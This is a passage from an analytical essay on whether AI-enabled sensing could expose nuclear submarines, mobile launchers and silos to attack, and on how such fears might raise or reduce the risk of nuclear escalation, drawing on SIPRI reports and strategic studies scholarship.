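The last column is closer to the American case, since American patrol areas are about ten times larger. A fourfold gain in range would leave boats in coastal seas badly exposed but make almost no difference in the open ocean. Such a gain would also be hard to achieve with software, because where sound spreads evenly in all directions, it is sixteen times fainter at four times the distance.

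Stefanick's assumptions mostly favour the attacker, since he leaves out false alarms, decoys and any attempt by the defender to go after the hunters. But he also assumes that the hunters use only their own sonar. Press advises judging whole systems of sensors, and the United States would also have seabed microphones and years of knowledge about where its rivals patrol. Above all, it would try to start trailing submarines at their ports, which would remove the need to search for them. Stefanick agrees that this is the most plausible way to threaten missile submarines, but he doubts that it would work for long, because the defender can search behind its own boats for anyone following them.

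### What AI has done so far

The clearest public demonstration came in July 2026, during a multinational naval exercise near Hawaii. Two American helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are floating microphones, and an AI system called SensorMAX monitored the sound and helped the crews identify targets. Its maker, Lockheed Martin (2026), says a crew could monitor eight buoys at once, twice as many as before. Lockheed Martin and Military Times' *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (2026) both report that operators on the ground retrained the system on new sounds in under five minutes and sent the update to the helicopters over an encrypted link.

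A company engineer told Fabey, in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, that initial identification "performed better than expected". Defence Connect's *AI-powered submarine hunter demonstrates the future of allied undersea warfare* gives no detection range or error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much better. Monitoring twice as many buoys may let a crew cover twice the area, but it does not extend the range of any one buoy. Fast retraining may be the more useful advance, because depth, seabed and temperature change how a submarine sounds from a distance.

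Published research on AI and sonar is encouraging but limited. Stefanick finds that neural networks can beat older methods at particular tasks when they have enough training data, and that they do best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics. They still get worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. Nobody has published a comprehensive test of how well they work as ocean conditions change.

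After sensors detect faint contacts, tracking software also has to decide which ones belong to the same boat. It can mistakenly join false alarms into convincing tracks of submarines that do not exist. Above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. Faster processing alone would therefore not solve the problem, but AI could help by producing fewer false alarms.

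Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only incrementally. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. The Belfer Center's summary of his article limits this conclusion to fleets that are survivable now, so it doesn't cover navies whose submarines are already easy to follow.

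Other sensors add less, and magnetic detection is an example. A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the effect fades with the cube of the distance, and Stefanick puts the usual detection range at about one kilometre. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could extend this to six. The signal there is 216 times weaker than at one kilometre, so software would have to pick it out from far more natural noise, and a decoy could imitate it more easily. In April 2025 Chinese researchers reported testing a quantum magnetic sensor carried by a drone. A drone can cover water much faster than a submarine, but near a hostile coast it would have to survive air defences.

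Satellites are better at watching ports than at finding submerged submarines. Citing a 1987 book by Stefanick, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) write in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect these waves, but only in a narrow, high-resolution mode that requires knowing where to look. A submarine moving at five knots, 100 metres down, makes no detectable waves, so the satellite would record no wave signal for AI to analyse.

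But Fetter and Sankaran think satellites could detect a navy preparing to send its submarines out, which might tempt an enemy to strike before the submarines leave. Overall, they think several technologies together might allow an attacker to track submarines and launchers, but the same technologies could help defenders deceive the attacker and keep in touch with their forces.

### Combining sensors and sending drones

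China has the most ambitious public plan for sensor fusion at sea. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's "Transparent Ocean" programme would have five layers. The first would be microphones and observatories on the seabed, connected by cables, and the second would be buoys that relay their data. Ships and aircraft would form the third layer and satellites the fourth. The fifth would be AI, in what Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain", which would combine the data from the other layers. Horowitz says the system is still in research and prototyping. He thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent, partly because communicating underwater is difficult.

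Some Chinese engineers are more confident. In 2025, Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reported that a study led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute suggested AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raised the possibility that the claim was psychological warfare. According to Asia Times, two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds.

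Even a 5% survival rate may be too high for an attacker. If ten submarines are at sea and each has an independent 5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 40%.

City St George's, a university in London, published another forecast that goes beyond the evidence. It suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s, as AI moves from assisting detection to directing it, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a network that can find submarines across an ocean.

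The hardware for uncrewed underwater vehicles is further along. By autumn 2025, China was testing two designs about 40 metres long in the South China Sea, with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres and a claimed speed of 37 kilometres an hour. They presumably cannot cover that range at that speed. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a smaller vehicle that could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour but only 560 kilometres at about twice that speed.

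Horowitz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that autonomous vehicles might shadow missile submarines. AI could steer such a vehicle and decide when to slow down, but it cannot supply the energy for a long chase. Diesel engines extend the range but are noisy.

A relay of vehicles could share the work, but each would have to signal the next, and underwater signals travel mainly by sound. Stefanick assumes that these signals carry 10 kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres with vehicles spaced that far apart would take about 100,000 vehicles, plus many more under repair or in transit. Giving each vehicle a longer range would not reduce that number, and the submarine could probably hear the signals.

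### Noisy boats and narrow waters

These obstacles matter much less when a submarine has to pass through a known gap. Chinese submarines leaving the East China Sea for the Pacific can use the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated that an American seabed array there could hear a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90. Covering the strait against a slow submarine would take two arrays at the longest range and 25 at the shortest. Better AI could narrow that difference, and because the sensors stay in place, they can collect the local data it needs. Press's argument is strongest here because the hunter knows where to listen and can practise every time a submarine goes through.

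China and Russia can avoid such gaps by keeping their missile submarines in protected seas near home, known as bastions. There the defender can place its own microphones, fly aircraft overhead, and use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects the echoes. The defender also collects the best training data for its AI. The longer an American submarine searches there, the more likely it is to reveal itself.

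Stefanick describes this as a race between two random searches. If the defender finds hunters at rate *a* and a hunter finds its target at rate *b*, the defender's chance of succeeding first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the defender is three times as fast, it wins 75% of the time. An attacker that had to win five independent races like this would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

Decoys could slow the hunter further. Russia's Surrogat, an uncrewed vehicle that can imitate a submarine, has an advertised range of about 1,400 kilometres. Stefanick notes that playing a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker may be enough, so AI-generated sound would be an incremental improvement. He concludes that new technology will probably protect missile submarines more than it threatens them for the next 20 years. His argument is weaker in peacetime, when the defender cannot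 simply sink a boat that it finds following one of its submarines.

It is still uncertain how noisy Chinese submarines are. Horowitz says the Chinese navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American surveillance. But a retired American naval intelligence officer testified in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the United States to be confident of finding them once a crisis began. He wanted American attack submarines to follow every Chinese missile submarine from the start of its patrol. In a war over Taiwan, those attack submarines would also have to sink ships and protect aircraft carriers.

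American missile submarines are probably the quietest in the world and have no need to enter the waters where China is building its network. Among American boats, Horowitz worries mainly about attack submarines operating near Taiwan. A small navy with only one missile submarine at sea is more vulnerable, because an enemy needs to follow only that boat and can wait for it outside the harbour.

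## How does the argument enter the case that AI raises the risk of nuclear escalation?

Analysts describe several ways in which doubt about whether nuclear forces would survive an attack could lead to nuclear war, and only some of them require AI that works. Geist and Lohn argue that AI that cannot find a single launcher may still be dangerous if a government fears it.

Three publications from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cover much of the case that AI raises the risk of nuclear escalation. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, edited by Boulanin (2019), collects essays by 14 experts from Europe, Russia and the United States. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) is the final report of the same project. In June 2025, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer published *Impact of Military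 Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper about AI used outside nuclear weapon systems.

### From doubt to war

The most direct danger is that a stronger state decides in a crisis that it can disarm its enemy. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that AI may embolden a state to attack a rival's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Such an attack succeeds only if the AI works against almost every launcher and submarine. But leaders could order it because they wrongly believe the AI works, and their enemy would then retaliate with its surviving nuclear weapons.

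A weaker state may fire first because it expects to lose its weapons, even if its rival's AI does not work. But firing first at a stronger state invites destruction, so the weaker state's leaders would also have to think that an attack was coming anyway. They are most likely to think so late in a crisis or during a conventional war.

A government can drift into launch on warning more easily, since it can adopt the policy in peacetime without firing anything. In his chapter of Boulanin's volume, Horowitz argues that AI could speed up conventional war so much that a weaker nuclear state fears it would lose almost immediately. That fear alone might lead it to adopt launch on warning, or to authorise local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz adds that the problem comes from speed, so hypersonic missiles could have the same effect without AI.

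Under launch on warning, leaders' belief that their missiles are exposed can do a lot of harm even if nobody has found a launcher. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one crisis day in 1,000. If leaders put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in 100,000, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If they come to believe that AI has exposed their missiles, and raise their estimate to one in 1,000, they would judge the same alarm about 50% likely to be real. These figures are invented, but they show why von Hippel worries about what Russian officers believe.

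A state that fears a counterforce strike can also build more weapons. This is the slowest response and the least certain to end badly, because a state whose new weapons are hard to destroy has less reason to fire early. But its rival may see the build-up as a threat and build more weapons too. Chernavskikh and Palayer also expect such states to widen the conditions under which they would use nuclear weapons, which makes it easier for an enemy to meet one of those conditions by mistake.

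Finally, a state may mistake a conventional attack for the start of a disarming strike. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles with either kind of warhead, so an attack on one kind of force can look like an attack on the other. AI could add to this risk if it works well enough to help hit an important target, even if it can't find hidden missiles. Ukraine has used drones with AI to strike Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the air attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons, which Chernavskikh and Palayer link to Russian concern about drone raids. Russia changed its doctrine but did not use nuclear weapons, so the case shows more about Russia's alarm at the raids than about whether they lead to escalation.

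Justin Bronk gives a less obvious example in the 2019 volume. Britain's Royal Air Force had about 145 Typhoon fighters, but only about 55 were generally available for the front line, partly because pilots needed others for training. Combat aircraft that fly themselves need no training flights, so an air force could send far more of a fleet that size into battle. China, Russia, North Korea and Pakistan rely heavily on ground-based air defences to protect important sites. If an enemy could send enough aircraft to overwhelm those defences, these countries might fear for their nuclear weapons, whatever the enemy intended.

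AI could cause such a misunderstanding without anyone ordering it to act. American and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

### SIPRI's sources and remedies

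In the 2019 volume, Jean-Marc Rickli makes an argument close to the Lieber–Press thesis. He writes that the main short-term danger to deterrence is the combination of autonomy and sensor fusion, which could make second-strike forces less likely to survive, or make them seem so. But he does not cite Lieber and Press, and neither does Horowitz in his chapter. Rickli relies partly on Geist and Lohn, and quotes their finding that feared capabilities can matter as much as real ones.

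Rickli's account of submarines would have been better if it had drawn on Lieber and Press. He writes that deterrence became stable once states put missiles on submarines, because only a submarine's commander knew its location. But the United States trailed Soviet submarines, so the past was less safe than he suggests.

Chernavskikh and Palayer also reason much as Lieber and Press do but do not cite them. They take their definition of strategic stability from the 2020 report. They are closer to the critics on whether arsenals are vulnerable. Citing the political scientist Charles Glaser, they expect key second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term. They think smaller arsenals, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may be more vulnerable.

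Press and SIPRI's authors agree more on the problem than on the remedies. Press would make arsenals harder to destroy, while SIPRI's authors mostly want to change how states operate them and talk about them. Contributors to the 2019 volume suggest no-first-use pledges, lower alert levels, more openness, and an agreement not to use AI to interfere with command systems. According to SIPRI's announcement, the 2020 report adds joint work on AI safety, AI for arms control, and limits on AI in nuclear forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer propose hotlines, training in how to challenge an AI system's advice, and several layers of human approval before any nuclear launch.

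These measures cost less than new missiles and do more to prevent accidents. But the states that most fear a disarming strike have the most reason to refuse them. A government that takes its missiles off alert can no longer fire them before they are hit, which is hard to accept unless it trusts them to survive. Press's remedy does not depend on trust, though a rival may find new missiles threatening. States could combine the two approaches by first making their forces survivable and then lowering their alert levels.

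### When belief and technology diverge

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that trust in a new technology tends to pass through three stages. At first people expect too much of it and may stop checking its work. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft because they trusted the system's identification. After accidents and disappointments, people trust the technology less than it deserves, as when Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better ones were available. With more experience, people's trust comes to match what the technology can do.

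Horowitz thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for strategic stability, because leaders who overrate their AI surveillance may take risks in a crisis. He cites Lieber and Press once, for the idea that drones could watch mobile launchers continuously and make counterforce strikes more effective. He adds, without citing them, that algorithms might combine data fast enough to follow launchers in nearly real time. He then repeats the doubts he and his colleagues raised in 2019 about tracking every launcher and striking in time.

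His model is mainly about people who use a technology, but a state that fears AI-enabled counterforce is the technology's target and has far less chance to learn about it. The target never sees the results when the attacker practices on real patrols, so it may keep fearing a system that its owner no longer trusts, or ignore one that works. Geist and Lohn expect the risk to fall as states come to understand a new capability, but the owner seems more likely than the target to gain that understanding.

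Even a government with this capability can't rehearse the whole attack. It may learn that it can follow ten launchers in peacetime, but not whether it can follow and hit all of them once the enemy has dispersed them and started jamming. This uncertainty should make a careful government hesitate, but an overconfident one may overlook it.

Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would share information about systems that their rivals might encounter, which could stop an accident from escalating. The agreement would do less to calm fears of counterforce, because a government cannot easily prove what its image-analysis software cannot do. Horowitz also warns that states unsure of their second-strike forces may be the least willing to promise human control over nuclear launches.

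### What Chinese researchers fear

The clearest public evidence of such fears comes from China. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that American AI could help find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut the time it takes to make nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

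If they were right, some launchers would be much easier to hit. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 10 to 20 kilometres in 15 to 30 minutes, but only one in 90 seconds. After another ten minutes of missile flight, it could be anywhere in an area of roughly 870 to 2,200 square kilometres with the longer delay, or about 185 with the shorter one. But this matters only if the attacker loses sight of the launcher after finding it. If a drone keeps the launcher in view, planners can update its position while the president decides, so a quicker decision helps little.

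Buckley's review is good evidence that Chinese military researchers are worried. It is weaker evidence of what China's leaders think, because military researchers are supposed to look for threats, and it does not show that the United States can find the missiles.

China is building more nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that it has about 620 warheads and describes new missile submarines and a renewed nuclear role for some bombers. China has also built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. Silos are a plausible answer to AI that finds hidden missiles, because satellites can already see them easily, so AI adds little to the search, and an attacker has to use warheads on each one. Sending two to each silo would take about 640 of the roughly 1,800 warheads that the United States has deployed.

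Empty silos make the attacker's task harder. Liang (2026) reports in Arms Control Today that, according to American intelligence, China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. If that share applies to all 320 silos, about 107 hold missiles. An attacker that could not tell which ones were loaded would have to hit them all, using six warheads for every missile. AI might help identify the loaded silos by spotting the traffic that goes with loading them.

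None of this shows that fear of AI caused China's build-up. Chernavskikh and Palayer think one cause is probably concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous. But the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that China has wanted a credible second-strike force for decades, so the aim predates the current worry about AI. American missile defences give China another reason to want more warheads, and it may also want greater status or more leverage in a war over Taiwan. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes China's motives as still uncertain.

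China's government restated in November 2025 that it would not use nuclear weapons first and would keep only the minimum force it needs. It has typically stored its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime, which makes a hasty launch difficult. Storing them together would be more worrying than a larger arsenal, because it would make a false alarm more dangerous.

### From a lead in AI to a disarming strike

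Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a state with a large lead in AI could speed up the gradual trend that Lieber and Press describe. He thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it would cost too much. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, AI could do most of the intellectual work behind military hardware and make it about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading state could then afford satellites to find launchers and submarines, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived.

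Pimpale cites Lieber and Press on accuracy and extends their point about smaller warheads. He thinks a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

AI is already speeding up research, so that part of the argument is plausible. Getting from research to thousands of working satellites and interceptors is harder. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show where AI could save money. Research and development made up 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. The other 31 to 51% went on production, including materials, parts and technicians' work. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%.

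Pimpale partly answers this by saying that parts are expensive largely because of the research and testing behind them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. But he says his forecast does not require progress in robotics, and without better robots people would still have to assemble tens of thousands of interceptors. Research is also a smaller share of each interceptor's cost at that volume, so AI could reduce the cost by less.

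His missile defence example depends on an even larger saving. He supposes that a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, then imagines the interceptor's price falling a hundredfold, to $100,000. After a tenfold drop, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile. After a threefold drop, it would still cost more than three times as much, and the state building missiles would keep its advantage.

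The satellites would also have trouble detecting submarines. Pimpale suggests laser sensors that could detect a submarine down to 200 metres, but only in clear weather. If the sky above each of five submarines is clear half the time, independently of the others, satellites could detect all five at once only about 3% of the time. Underwater drones would have to follow the submarines the rest of the time, and making drones cheaper would not give them enough energy for a long chase.

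Pimpale's scenario is also much more plausible if the leading state stays far ahead in AI for the years it takes to build new sensor systems. Pimpale says the United States will launch the first satellite of a planned radar constellation in 2028. Rivals can watch such a system grow over several years, and a rival that obtained similar AI in that time could build cheaper decoys, silos and submarines.

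His warning about fear does not depend on any of these costs. States that expect to lose their deterrent may build more weapons, rely more on launch on warning, or try to hold back the leader's AI. Pimpale mentions poisoning training data, sabotaging training runs and, at the extreme, attacking data centres. Because these measures work only before the lead becomes too large, a lagging state may feel pressure to act years before anyone can threaten its missiles.

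### Could better warning steady a crisis?

AI could also make a crisis safer. Horowitz argues that if algorithms recognise a missile launch sooner, leaders have more time to think. AI might also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, suppose it cuts them from one crisis day in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and still detects 99% of real attacks:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm in a 30-day crisis | 3% | 0.3% |
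| Chance that an alarm is real, if leaders put the daily risk of attack at 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% |
| The same, if they put it at 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |

The new, better system makes false alarms rarer but more convincing. Suppose frightened leaders, who put the daily risk of attack at one in 1,000, would fire only if they thought an attack at least 60% likely. They would ignore an alarm from the old system but act on one from the new system. Leaders willing to fire at 40% would act on an alarm from either system, so the new one would be much safer because it raises far fewer false alarms.

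In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction when his screens showed five American missiles. He later explained that the system was new and that five missiles made no sense as a first strike. If the system had been right for years, he might have found it harder to trust his own judgement. Horowitz suggests that a little distrust of a good warning system may be a useful safeguard. Developers would also have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks, so nobody could be sure how it would perform in a real one.

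Better intelligence about a rival's intentions may help more. If AI can show that the rival's bombers and submarines are following their normal routines, leaders have reason to lower their estimate of the risk of an attack. If they lower it from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the chance that an alarm from the AI system is real falls from 91% to 9%.

AI could also help states check compliance with arms control agreements, as SIPRI proposed in 2020. There is less to check now because New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House notes. Sensors that can count mobile missile launchers can also help target them, a risk that any new treaty covering these missiles will have to address. States could reduce it by counting launchers at their bases on agreed dates and not tracking them after they leave.
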